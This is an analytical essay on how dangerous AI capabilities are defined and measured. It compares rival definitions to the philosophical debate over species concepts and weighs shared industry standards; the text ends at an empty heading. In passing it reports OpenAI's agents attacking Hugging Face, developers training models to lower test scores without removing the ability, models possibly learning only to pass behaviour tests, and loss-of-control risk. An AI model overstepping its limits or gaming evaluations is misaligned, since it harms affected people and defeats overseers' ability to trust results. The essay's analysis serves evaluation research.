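# One definition or several for dangerous AI capabilities

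## Defining a dangerous capability

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside evaluators run their own. Rules in California and the European Union now also refer to capability levels. In this field, a capability is what a model can do when a competent person prompts it and gives it tools for the task, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. A capability is dangerous if it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards in place.

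In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to name an actor and an outcome before testing. A state laboratory already has money, staff and equipment, while a novice has almost none of these, so the same model may help one a lot and the other hardly at all. Evaluators call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline, such as an internet search or the tools available in a certain year. Developers choose different baselines, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, so two reports of "low uplift" may not describe the same comparison.

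METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of attaching fixed consequences to capabilities in 2023, and a company piloted the first such policy that September. In connection with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of these policies, usually known as safety frameworks, contained capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, presents capability thresholds as a compromise between limits on training compute and limits on risk. The computing power used to train a model is easy to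 measure but is a poor guide to danger. Limits on the probability and severity of harm would most directly address what people care about, but developers cannot yet estimate those quantities reliably.

### Word, construct, measure and threshold

Two organisations that say they use the same definition of a dangerous capability may share any of four things: a word, a construct, a measure, or a threshold and the action that follows from it. Helping a non-expert with biology is a useful example because nearly everyone in the field worries about it.

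People can use the same term for a capability and mean different things. "Biological capability" may refer to what a model knows, how well it coaches a beginner, or what it can design without human help. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives a similar example with mathematical ability. Software engineers and cognitive scientists both use the term, but the engineers want to know how accurate a model will be in their application, while the cognitive scientists want to compare it with human thinking.

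The construct is the property the evaluator wants to measure, as distinct from the test. In the biology case, it might be how much a model raises the chance that a person without specialist training completes dangerous laboratory work. How much a model speeds up a trained virologist is a different construct, though the same word covers both.

Evaluators can measure a model's dangerous capabilities by comparing its answers to exam questions with those of experts, by asking novices to write a laboratory plan with or without the model, or by watching novices work in a laboratory. These measures may give different results. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a sequence of steps.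 The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones, and a null result in a trial of that size does not rule out a modest effect. Still, the first study measured protocol writing, so it does not show that the model makes novices more likely to succeed in the laboratory.

The threshold is the point at which a stated action is required. Two bodies could run the same trial, accept the same number and still act at different points, or one could hold back a release where the other only files a report. A body can also set a threshold without specifying how to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic's policy at the time because only one of its thresholds was quantitative, and the company did not say how it would measure that one. The Frontier Model Forum's list of open questions includes how to determine that a model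 has crossed a threshold.

Social scientists have long drawn most of these distinctions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from political science with four levels: the broad "background concept", the explicit "systematized concept", the instruments, and the measurements they produce. The background concept corresponds roughly to what people associate with the word, and the systematized concept to the construct. Instruments and measurements both belong under the measure. The scheme leaves out the action because a theory of measurement doesn't cover the decisions people make afterward. In practice, the scheme helps separate disputes about what to measure from disputes about how well a test measures it. For example, a policymaker who cannot assess a scoring procedure can still have a view on whether to worry about novices or experts.

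### Bridgman's operationalism

One way to end disputes about constructs is to replace the constructs with operational definitions, which specify the procedure and result that decide whether a term applies. A model would then, by definition, have the biological capability if it scored above a certain mark on a certain test.

The idea goes back to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, which broke every existing gauge, so he had to devise new ones to measure them. Einstein's theory of relativity also troubled him, because it showed that physicists had talked for centuries about simultaneous events in distant places without specifying how to check whether they were simultaneous. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that a concept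 means "nothing more than a set of operations".

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it end over end and counts. For a large tract of land, surveyors measure a base line, sight distant points from both ends and calculate from the angles. They assume that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Distances to the stars can be measured only with light. Bridgman called the first kind of length "tactual" and the other "optical". He held that because the operations differ, length by ruler and length by light signal are two concepts, and strictly speaking each should have its own name. He accepted the common name for convenience, as long as both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be carried out. Even then, he thought that finer measurements, or measurements under unfamiliar conditions, might someday show that the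 numbers differ.

By the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers had rejected the strict version of operationism. *Operationism again* recounts Bertrand Russell's 1928 argument that concepts would multiply without end, because anyone who separates length measured by ruler from length measured by triangulation has no good place to stop. Carl Hempel later objected that science would have to give up a simple and unified account of nature. Some theoretical concepts are also useful in physics even though no direct operation corresponds to them.

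A different objection matters more for AI evaluators, which is that a test cannot be wrong if it defines the capability. Donald Gillies pointed out that asking whether a method of measurement is valid makes sense only if the concept means more than the method. If a model has memorised the answers to a biology quiz, a strict operationalist who has defined the capability by that quiz must credit the model with the capability, and has no way to express the suspicion that something went wrong.

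Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula, taken out of context, went too far. Psychologists still use operational definitions, but more modestly. They agree provisionally on what will count as evidence of hunger or anxiety, without claiming that hunger or anxiety is nothing more than that evidence. Bridgman's warning that procedures can agree in one range and diverge in another still holds, because it never depended on the theory of meaning.

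### Construct validity

Psychologists also developed the concept of construct validity, which strict operationalism lacked. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its makers say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in 1955, for attributes that nobody can observe directly. To assess it, researchers can check whether the tasks cover the important parts of the construct, whether scores agree with other tests of the same construct and not with tests of something else, and whether scores predict what happens outside the test.

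AI researchers don't always provide evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles reviewed, 78 percent defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with many competing definitions or no clear one. Across all the articles, 53 percent presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them coded. The sample covers benchmarks of every kind, so the figures describe the field as a whole and don't show how good a given company's biology tests are.

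Validity also depends on how the result will be used. Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument valid enough in one context may not be in another, so each new use calls for a new examination. This matters for sharing instruments. A quiz on laboratory methods might rank models well by knowledge yet give a company little evidence of what a novice could do with any of them.

### What it is for a model to be capable

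A threshold refers to what a model is able to do, but even a valid test shows only how it performed. To explain the difference, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

Their fuller version starts with a fixed set of tasks and a criterion of success. A model can then do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions (the prompt, the sampling settings, the surrounding software) under which its output reliably succeeds whenever doing X is the end that best explains that output. This doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions. To test for a capability in practice, the evaluator varies the input. If a model that answers "57" to "23 + 34" is really adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces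 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything fails the first check. Its correct answer is a coincidence, as is a memorised correct answer.

Evaluators following this account query the model many times under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check whether the remaining attempts reliably succeed under at least one set. The reliability required depends on the capability, and for some harms a single success may be cause for concern.

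Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. A model that succeeds reliably under one set of conditions has the capability, even if it fails under a dozen others. Failures alone cannot rule the capability out, because no evaluator can try every set of conditions. Refusals are even weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. In Harding and Sharadin's view, training a model to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, without changing how well it does when it tries. An external filter that blocks every harmful answer also leaves the model's general ability in place, although the deployed product lacks it. METR counted commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies.

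Harding and Sharadin acknowledge gaps in their account. If safety training ensured that no prompt could make a model attempt a harmful task, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, but the conditional might still be true. To fix this, they suggest restricting the conditional to actions the model has some real likelihood of taking. They also set aside what people can do by using a model. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware with help from a model that could not write it alone. Helping a non-expert in biology is the same kind of case, so the account supplies only part of what a biology threshold requires.

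*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) starts from psychometrics instead and treats a capability as a hidden property that predicts success on tasks of varying difficulty. It too distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are what a model tends to do. Neither approach specifies which tasks to set, so evaluators who agree on what "capable" means can still disagree about what a model must be able to do before anyone should act.

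### Who uses the definitions

That choice of tasks depends on the purpose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which draws on Harding and Sharadin's account, includes tracking progress, estimating risks, assuring safety and predicting behaviour among the aims of evaluation. The table lists five users and what each would need from a definition.

| User | What the user has to decide or find out | What the user needs from a definition |
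|---|---|---|
| Company deciding on release | Whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards | A verdict before the release date, an action fixed in advance, and enough elicitation that customers do not discover the capability first |
| Government institute tracking progress | How fast capabilities are growing across models and years | Constant tasks, scoring and baseline, on a scale that current models do not exhaust |
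| Outside auditor | Whether the company's claims hold up | Terms precise enough for a second party to reach the same verdict with limited time and access |
| Legislator | Which developers have which duties, and from when | Terms that a regulator or court can apply to companies with different tests, and that last for some years |
| Team designing safeguards | What to block, and for whom | The step at which the model helps, the kind of user it helps, and results with safeguards on and off |

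Practical limits also shape these needs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A voluntary standard among evaluators states that an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more. An auditor with so little time can hardly use a definition that takes a months-long laboratory trial to apply, however valid the trial. Those who decide which companies to audit have a different problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) selects companies by performance on general benchmarks, but acknowledges that a specialised system might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly overall. It adds that stakeholders differ in how many needless audits they would accept to avoid missing a necessary one.

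Can these five users share the same word, construct, measure, and threshold with its action? For each of the four that they cannot share, which user would make a wrong decision by using another user's version?

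## The dispute over how to define species

Biologists have argued for most of a century about whether one definition of "species" can serve everyone who classifies living things, and philosophers have joined them since the 1980s. They have worked out most of the options open to people who now disagree about how to define dangerous AI capabilities: keep a single definition, keep several, drop the word, or treat the rival definitions as different evidence for the same thing.

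Philosophers long treated species as the standard example of a natural kind, a grouping that reflects divisions in the world and not only the interests of the people classifying. If organisms came in sharply separate kinds whose members were all alike, taxonomists would only have to find those kinds. Dupré (1999) points out in *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account* that Darwin gave them reason not to expect such kinds. Evolution produces gradual variation, with gaps that are sharp in some groups and barely visible in others. Taxonomists also want a name to convey as much as possible about an organism, so that anyone who hears "fox" can infer a good deal about its body and habits, and they want their groups to match the course of evolution. These two aims can conflict. Monists think biologists should settle on one concept of species, while pluralists think several are legitimate because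 each serves a different purpose.

### Interbreeding, descent and way of life

The best-known definition, usually called the biological species concept, defines a species as a group of organisms that breed with one another, or could, and do not breed with any others. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr was its leading defender. Where barriers to breeding are complete, a useful mutation can spread within a group but not beyond it, so each group evolves separately and gradually comes to look different from its neighbours. Grouping organisms by who breeds with whom would then identify both the groups that evolve as a unit and the groups most worth naming.

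Organisms that reproduce without sex don't fit the definition, because each is isolated from everything except its own ancestors and descendants. Mayr accepted that, strictly speaking, asexual organisms form no species. The philosopher of biology David Hull suggested counting an asexual organism and its descendants as a species, which saves the theory but is no use to working taxonomists. Bacteria are even harder to classify because they reproduce asexually but also pass genes between lineages, so their family tree looks more like a net. Dupré remarks that if taxonomists named a new species at every point where lineages join, they would have countless species, many of which would last only minutes.

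Palaeontologists cannot observe which fossil animals interbred, so they have to judge from the shapes of bones and shells. Ring species are hard to classify even when the animals are alive and easy to observe. In a ring species, each population breeds with the next one around an obstacle, such as a mountain range, until the two ends meet and do not breed with each other. The greenish warblers around the Tibetan Plateau are the standard example, although genetic work suggests that the chain broke at times. The end populations are connected through their neighbours but do not interbreed where they meet, so the interbreeding definition supports counting them as either one species or two.

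Plants often hybridise. Several American oaks have lived side by side for millions of years and exchanged significant genetic material, yet they have stayed recognisably different. The biologist Michael Ghiselin was willing to call them one large, varied species. Dupré objects that this protects the definition from the evidence. Breeding barriers were supposed to explain how groups stay distinct while they evolve, and the oaks have stayed distinct without them. Blackberries and their relatives vary a great deal but have no clear gaps between groups, so botanists are unlikely ever to agree on how to divide them. Conversely, some species consist of scattered populations that exchange almost no genes yet show little or no sign of diverging, so something other than interbreeding must keep them alike.

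The several phylogenetic concepts define a species by descent. Its members must share a set of ancestors that formed a new branch of the evolutionary tree. On the strict version, a group must contain all the descendants of those ancestors and nothing else. Descent applies to asexual as well as sexual organisms, and it suits biologists who want to reconstruct the history of life. But it doesn't settle how small a branch can be and still count as a species. Many subspecies and local races are branches too, and if each became a species, the classification would be too fine for most other users. Foresters, however, often need the finer groups. They may care more about geographic races than about species, because a shared species name can mislead them about trees that need quite different conditions. The strict rule also has awkward results for larger groups. Crocodiles branched off from the main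 reptile line before birds did, so a group that includes crocodiles and the other reptiles has to include birds. Dupré thought it worse than pointless to persuade people that birds are reptiles, though many systematists now classify them that way.

Ecological concepts define a species by its way of life. Leigh Van Valen's 1976 version, which used oaks as a central example, defines a species as a lineage that occupies its own adaptive zone, roughly the resources and dangers to which it is suited. Under this definition, oaks that hybridise can remain separate species, and asexual organisms can have species too. The concept may be less useful to historians of life, because closely related species can be ecologically interchangeable, and an ecologist can ignore differences between them that matter a great deal to their later evolution. Dupré also imagines a population of rats from several related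 species that divides into scavengers, insect-eaters and plant-eaters, with divisions that cut across ancestry. An ecologist might need those groups, even though they would not appear as branches on a family tree.

The geneticist Alan Templeton distinguished two kinds of exchangeability, which can be used to compare defining species by breeding with defining them by ecological niche. Two organisms are "genetically exchangeable" if they can exchange genes, and "demographically exchangeable" if they share the same fundamental niche. Among asexual organisms, the groups that share a niche are broader than the groups that exchange genes, but among oaks they are narrower. Biologists therefore could not make the two definitions agree by making the breeding test uniformly stricter or looser.

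### Pluralists and their critics

Philip Kitcher gave pluralism its best-known philosophical defence in 1984. He argued that biologists' different legitimate interests justify different ways of grouping organisms. Some of their questions are historical, such as how human eyes evolved. Others are structural, such as how an eye develops in an embryo or gathers information. A biologist with a structural question may have no use for groups based on ancestry. Kitcher was also a realist and held that the resulting groups exist whether or not biologists ask about them.

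Critics have attacked each step of Kitcher's argument. In *Sets, species, and evolution*, Elliott Sober (1984) accepted that biologists use the genealogical conception, which an active research programme presupposes. He denied that they use the other conception, which treats species as natural kinds defined by their qualities. If he was right, one of Kitcher's two purposes existed more in philosophy than in biology. It is fair to ask any pluralist to show that working scientists have the purpose a second definition would serve, and that the first definition frustrates it. A purpose that someone could have is weaker support for a second definition.

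Stanford (1995), in *For Pluralism and Against Realism About Species*, accepts that several species concepts can be legitimate but rejects the further claim that there are several real kinds for them to match. He treats species concepts as ways of grouping organisms for study, which depend on what biologists want to explain at a particular time. People who must choose a definition for practical use can accept the first claim without settling the second, since they only need to know whether different definitions serve different purposes.

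Dupré recognised more real kinds than Kitcher did. His position, which he named promiscuous realism, is that there are many ways to sort organisms, that these cut across one another, and that each may follow real similarities and differences. Scientific classifications have no special privilege. Garlic and onions belong to one genus, but a cook has good reason to keep them apart, and the difference the cook relies on is real. Commerce has also shaped the scientific scheme. Linnaeus tried to unite the similar apples, pears, quinces and medlars in a single genus, but botanists later separated them, presumably because people grow and sell them as different fruits. One drawback of Dupré's position is that if nearly every useful grouping is real, showing that a grouping is real does little to recommend it over another.

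By 1999 Dupré was combining this pluralism with what he called a minimal monism. He argued that biologists should keep one general-purpose classification, with names as stable as possible, so that they can store and share information. They should reserve the word "species" for its basic units and not expect one theory to justify all of those units. Specialists who need other groupings can add their own. An ecologist, for example, can study scavenging rats as a group without insisting that they are a species.

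Dupré also distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. The first holds that different organisms need different principles of classification, for instance that bacteria need a different basis from birds. He thinks the fear that this will cause confusion is absurd, since few people would mix up the two. The second holds that the same organisms need different classifications for different purposes, and he admits that confusion is a more plausible worry here. In AI, defining dangerous ability differently for biology and for hacking is pluralism of the first kind, and is harmless. It is more contested for a company and a legislator to define the same biological ability differently.

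Hull defended the search for one concept largely as research policy. Scientists can find out how far a concept reaches only by applying it as widely as they can, and those who settle for several at the first sign of difficulty may never learn that one would have been enough. Pluralists also have to explain which concepts are legitimate, or else accept every concept that anyone proposes. But Hull acknowledged that biologists want a concept that covers all organisms, that they can apply in practice, and that matters to evolutionary theory, and that these demands conflict. The breeding test matters to theory but leaves out asexual organisms. A measure of overall similarity is easier to apply widely, but someone has to decide which similarities count.

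Hull's policy also depends on having time. A research community can use a promising concept for decades and learn from its failures, with little harm to anyone outside. The policy is harder to recommend to people who have to act on the concept in the meantime.

### Clusters of properties and the aims behind them

Some philosophers have tried to loosen the idea of a natural kind so that species fit it. Richard Boyd proposed that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He called it a homeostatic property cluster, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. No property has to be present in every member, so a three-legged fox is still a fox. For many species, interbreeding, common ancestry and shared conditions of life would all help keep the properties together. Each of the rival definitions might then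 describe one part of the mechanism.

Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon objected in 2015 that scientists successfully use kinds that don't have this structure. Some microbiologists, for example, group bacteria by measured similarity without claiming to know what keeps each group together. Other critics have asked how a mechanism that keeps properties constant is compatible with species evolving. Matthew Slater therefore drops the mechanism and requires only that the properties cluster stably. His account covers more cases, but Brigandt notes in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* that some scientists use a kind to explain why its properties occur together, and they need an account that includes the causes.

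Brigandt concludes that the search for a general theory of natural kinds has probably failed and proposes instead to study each kind together with the aims that lead people to refer to it. The world contains more divisions than anyone could use, so an aim is needed to explain why a particular division deserves attention. An aim also helps to settle where the boundary should run, because the best account of a kind is the one that serves the aim best. Brigandt considers individual aims rather than whole disciplines because two kinds in the same field may serve different aims, and one may be good for prediction but useless for explanation.

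Brigandt also includes practical, ethical and political aims, which is more controversial. Muhammad Ali Khalidi has argued that such interests can distract investigators from real causal patterns. Brigandt's examples include mosquitoes of the genus *Anopheles*, some of which carry malaria. The interbreeding concept once helped biologists distinguish several species and map where each lived, which improved their understanding of how the disease spreads. More recently, biologists have argued that the same aim, controlling malaria, now requires the phylogenetic concept because it draws finer distinctions.

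This example doesn't quite refute Khalidi. Concern about malaria determines which differences between mosquitoes are worth looking for, but biologists still have to find them, and a grouping that didn't reflect any real difference would not help control the disease. The example does show that a definition can reflect real differences in nature and still be wrong for a user, because it sorts at the wrong level of detail. Brigandt adds that aims can conflict within a single field. Conservationists may want to classify a population as a separate species so that the law protects it, or may want to avoid creating more tiny species than they can save.

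Laura Franklin-Hall's account of natural kinds comes closest in this literature to requiring one definition that suits everybody. She holds that a kind is natural if inquirers with very different aims and mental abilities would all recognise it. Brigandt rejects this account, doubting that any kind passes such a test, and prefers to consider the aims that people actually have. His doubt has less force against a shared definition of dangerous capabilities, which would have to suit only the companies, institutes, auditors, legislators and safeguard teams that use it, not every possible inquirer.

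### Several kinds or several signs

In 2007 the herpetologist Kevin de Queiroz proposed a way to keep a single concept of species without declaring most biologists mistaken. He observed that nearly all the rival definitions assume a species is a separately evolving lineage, meaning a population, or a connected set of populations, that persists over time and evolves independently of others. The definitions differ in which further property they require, such as inability to interbreed, a separate niche, or distinct ancestry. De Queiroz argued that lineages acquire these properties at different times after they split, and in no fixed order. For example, two young lineages may occupy different niches but still be able to interbreed, while two others may be unable to interbreed but live in much the same way.

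He therefore proposed removing the extra properties from the definition and treating them as evidence. A breeding barrier is a sign that two lineages have separated, and several signs make the case stronger. Lineages may still be separate if one sign is missing, because that property may not have evolved yet. The proposal explains why biologists agree about most old, well-separated species and disagree about recent splits.

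If a biologist rejects a definition of species because it fails her purpose, this may show that her purpose concerns a different kind, or only that the definition relied on a poor sign. The cases above don't all support the same conclusion.

The breeding test fails for fossils because the evidence is missing. Two extinct populations either exchanged genes or did not, and palaeontologists would use that information if they had it. They use shells because those are available. Bridgman likewise needed another instrument when his pressures broke the existing gauges, and most people would not infer that there were two sorts of pressure. Oaks are different because biologists can observe them breeding, and the breeding test puts the trees into one group when other evidence keeps them in several. De Queiroz can explain this well. If the question was always which lineages evolve separately, then gene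 exchange was a fallible way to tell, and it gave the wrong answer for oaks.

In the rat example, the different purpose does support a different grouping. An ecologist who groups scavengers from several ancestral lines would want the same groups even if she knew the whole family tree, because they reflect what the animals eat and what competes with them. But Dupré invented the example to show what is possible, and does not think the scavengers should count as a species. It therefore supports having several classifications of organisms more clearly than having several meanings of "species".

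These cases suggest testing the inference by asking whether the two parties would still disagree if both knew everything about the property that one of them calls basic. If they would agree, their definitions were competing signs of one thing. If they would still sort the cases differently, and each had good reason to, they were interested in different things from the start. A failed purpose alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Even a disagreement that would persist doesn't prove that both groupings are natural kinds, since Stanford could accept the disagreement and still attribute it to biologists' interests.

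Some disagreements remain that involve neither poor signs nor different kinds. A forester and a botanist may agree about how some trees are related but disagree about which level of the family tree deserves a name. Brent Mishler and Michael Donoghue argued in 1982 that evolutionary units are nested and overlap, so no single level is basic. They grouped organisms by descent, but they considered the choice of which groups to rank as species ultimately arbitrary and made it on practical grounds. De Queiroz's proposal faces a similar difficulty, because lineages contain smaller lineages and someone has to decide how separate is separate enough. Bacteria also exchange genes so freely that it may be unclear where one lineage ends. His proposal explains much of the conflict between definitions, but it doesn't remove every choice.

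The same test applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a biology quiz and a laboratory trial give different results on whether a model helps novices. If everyone would defer to what novices can accomplish with the model, the quiz was a poor sign of that ability, and its failure is no reason to recognise a second ability. People who worry about trained virologists would not defer to this, because what novices can do with the model does not show how much it helps virologists.

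### When to give up the word

Pluralists still have to decide what to do with the shared term. In 1992 Ereshefsky argued that biologists should drop "species" and speak instead of "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies", for groups based on interbreeding, ecology and descent. He thought that these groupings were real, but that the general category they supposedly all belonged to was of no use in biological theory. By 2010 he had changed his mind and thought that biologists could keep the word if they used it carefully, since students learn it early and it appears in field guides and laws.

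Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, treat species as one of many concepts that have fragmented. They mean that people once assumed the term had a single meaning, then found several meanings with none privileged, and now use different definitions for different theoretical work. Their other examples include acid, memory, health and intelligence. Chemists have several definitions of an acid and no longer argue about which is correct.

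They start by observing that exact definitions of ordinary concepts almost always meet counterexamples. For example, defining a bachelor as an unmarried man makes the Pope a bachelor. Philosophers and scientists who accept that no definition will be perfect begin to judge definitions by their usefulness, and they usually find that more than one is useful. Researchers also tend to adopt a term when they know only a few of the things they will later have to explain, then stretch it to cover related cases as they find them. They have had only a few years to stretch "dangerous capability", but its use has already spread from company policies to legislation.

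Taylor and Vickers recommend dropping a fragmented term in some debates but not others. The case for dropping it is stronger when the term has more theoretical roles and when more of an argument depends on its exact meaning. Questions about whether something "counts as" an instance are especially risky, and their example is whether Pluto is a planet. Materials scientists can be selective about dropping "hard", which may mean that a material resists scratching, denting, or breaking. They can keep using the word in conversation, but should say which property they mean when the differences matter.

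Taylor and Vickers argue that carefully defining a term each time does not reliably prevent misunderstanding, and they reject Ereshefsky's later view for this reason. Their example is a dispute in the philosophy of physics. Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, and Gordon Belot denied it. The two differed only slightly about what the theory contained, but that was enough to reverse the verdict. Frisch had explained how he was using the word "theory", yet other philosophers still took him to be wrong about electrodynamics. Readers bring their own sense of a familiar word and may ignore the definition or think it mistaken.

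Their case is strong for debates among philosophers, who can replace one phrase with another at will. Their claim that dropping a term unnecessarily does little harm is less convincing outside philosophy. When a law attaches duties to a term, replacing it may require amending the law, and courts and regulators will have to learn the new term. Their advice does support dropping the word selectively. "Dangerous capability" causes little trouble as the name of a research area. But in a sentence that determines whether a company may release a model, it meets both of their conditions, and a narrower phrase that names the task and the user would be safer.

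### Where the comparison with AI capabilities fails

Biologists discover species, or at least the differences and lines of descent they use to define them, whereas a danger threshold is partly a decision about what to tolerate. Two legislators could agree on every fact about a model, including how much it helps a novice and how likely that help is to lead to an attack, and still set different limits because they accept different amounts of risk. More research can narrow disagreements over thresholds by correcting errors about the risk, but it can't determine how much risk to accept.

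The contrast is only partial. Mishler and Donoghue hold that descent determines which organisms belong together, but that people choose which groups to rank as species. That choice is the closest thing in taxonomy to a threshold. When taxonomists rank a group differently, the usual result is confusion or a revised list, whereas a capability threshold in the wrong place may expose people to serious harm or keep a useful model from them. Brigandt argues that classifications should sometimes reflect the values of the people they affect, and not just those of the scientists who draw them up. His argument applies more strongly to a danger threshold, because the people at risk seldom write the definition.

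On Musheno's definition, danger also depends on circumstances outside the model. If companies that sell synthetic DNA became much better at refusing suspicious orders, a model's advice on how to obtain it might no longer matter, even though the model had not changed. Ecological concepts of species also refer to surroundings, but few taxonomists would rename an oak just because its surroundings had changed. Dupré's advice to keep names stable therefore only partly suits AI. A regulator can keep a definition's wording fixed for years, but which models it covers will change as other tools and defences improve.

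Unlike the organisms that taxonomists classify, AI developers know where the thresholds are, and crossing one may delay a release or require expensive safeguards. They can choose a baseline that makes a model's help look small, or train the model in ways that lower its score on a particular test without removing the ability. A definition that works well among disinterested researchers may fail once the people it binds have a stake in the result. For this reason, an auditor might want a stricter operational definition than a scientist would, even if both had the same construct in mind.

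The monist's best argument is also harder to apply to AI. De Queiroz can treat breeding barriers, niches and ancestry as signs of one thing because evolutionary theory describes a process, the splitting of lineages, that produces all of them. Nobody has identified a comparable process behind everything people call biological capability in an AI model. Knowing facts, coaching a beginner and designing a molecule might improve together because they draw on the same abilities, or separately as developers train for each. Without a theory connecting these tasks, anyone who claims that different tests measure a single dangerous capability has to rely on how closely the results agree and whether they keep agreeing as models change.

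## The case for one shared definition

People who want one definition of dangerous capabilities for the whole AI industry usually argue that it would be useful to companies and governments. They rarely argue that it would reflect a natural division. If everyone measured the same thing in the same way, outsiders could compare results from different companies and hold each to its promises. A company could also accept a limit on its models knowing that its rivals faced the same limit. OpenAI made detailed proposals of this kind in the autumn of 2026, including one to compare every company's models by a single number.

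### Comparison, promises and competition

Suppose three companies each run a small trial of whether their model helps novices with laboratory work. If they use the same tasks, baseline and kind of participants, a statistician can combine the trials and may detect an effect that no single trial was large enough to show. The combined result would describe the models as a group, so it wouldn't settle whether a particular model was safe. But if each company chose its own tasks and baseline, the trials would measure different things and each would remain inconclusive.

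Governments face the same difficulty. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI argues countries will find it harder to compare risks or respond to cross-border threats if they have different evaluations, reporting requirements and definitions of an AI incident.

Shared terms would also make promises easier to check. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a stock-market prospectus carries legal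 risk. Even an auditor with access to every internal record would need an agreed definition of "good enough" to judge whether Anthropic had kept its word.

A company that writes its own threshold can write it with its own models in mind, or revise it when a model comes close to it. Under a common definition, the company would first have to persuade its rivals or a standards body to agree.

Companies that take more precautions than their rivals may also lose business. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They say they increasingly make such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In its prospectus, which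 Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic likewise warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Both companies have an interest in making this argument, because they would benefit from rules that bind their rivals, but it holds whatever their motives. If two companies would prefer to be careful but each fears the other won't be, a common limit that both can verify lets both do so.

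Companies need a common measure to compare their results. To protect a cautious company, they also need a common threshold and a common action when a model reaches it, because a rival that reports the same score and keeps training still gets ahead. Developers have largely settled on similar wording for their biology thresholds, but similar wording is not enough for either purpose.

### Claims that outsiders can check

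An agreed definition helps auditors only if companies make claims precise enough to test. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that they don't yet do so. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She thinks durably reducing this risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and internationally. But she considers much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" premature, because companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. For example, companies publish results on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

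Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then learn enough about each other's precautions to try them, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and commercial reasons. Scientists who gain little from faster development could help set the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator announces only that a company's practices are adequate, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or overly friendly. Cotra acknowledges that trade secrets limit how much anyone can publish. When METR investigated a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

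Her argument supports shared standards in the long run, but it also gives a reason to share evidence before fixing thresholds. That reason is strongest for loss of control, which she says has no settled methods of measurement. Evaluators in biology and hacking at least have established tasks to set.

Three days after Cotra's essay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because new abilities make it hard to be as rigorous about AI models as engineers are about aircraft or nuclear plants.

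### OpenAI's call for international standards

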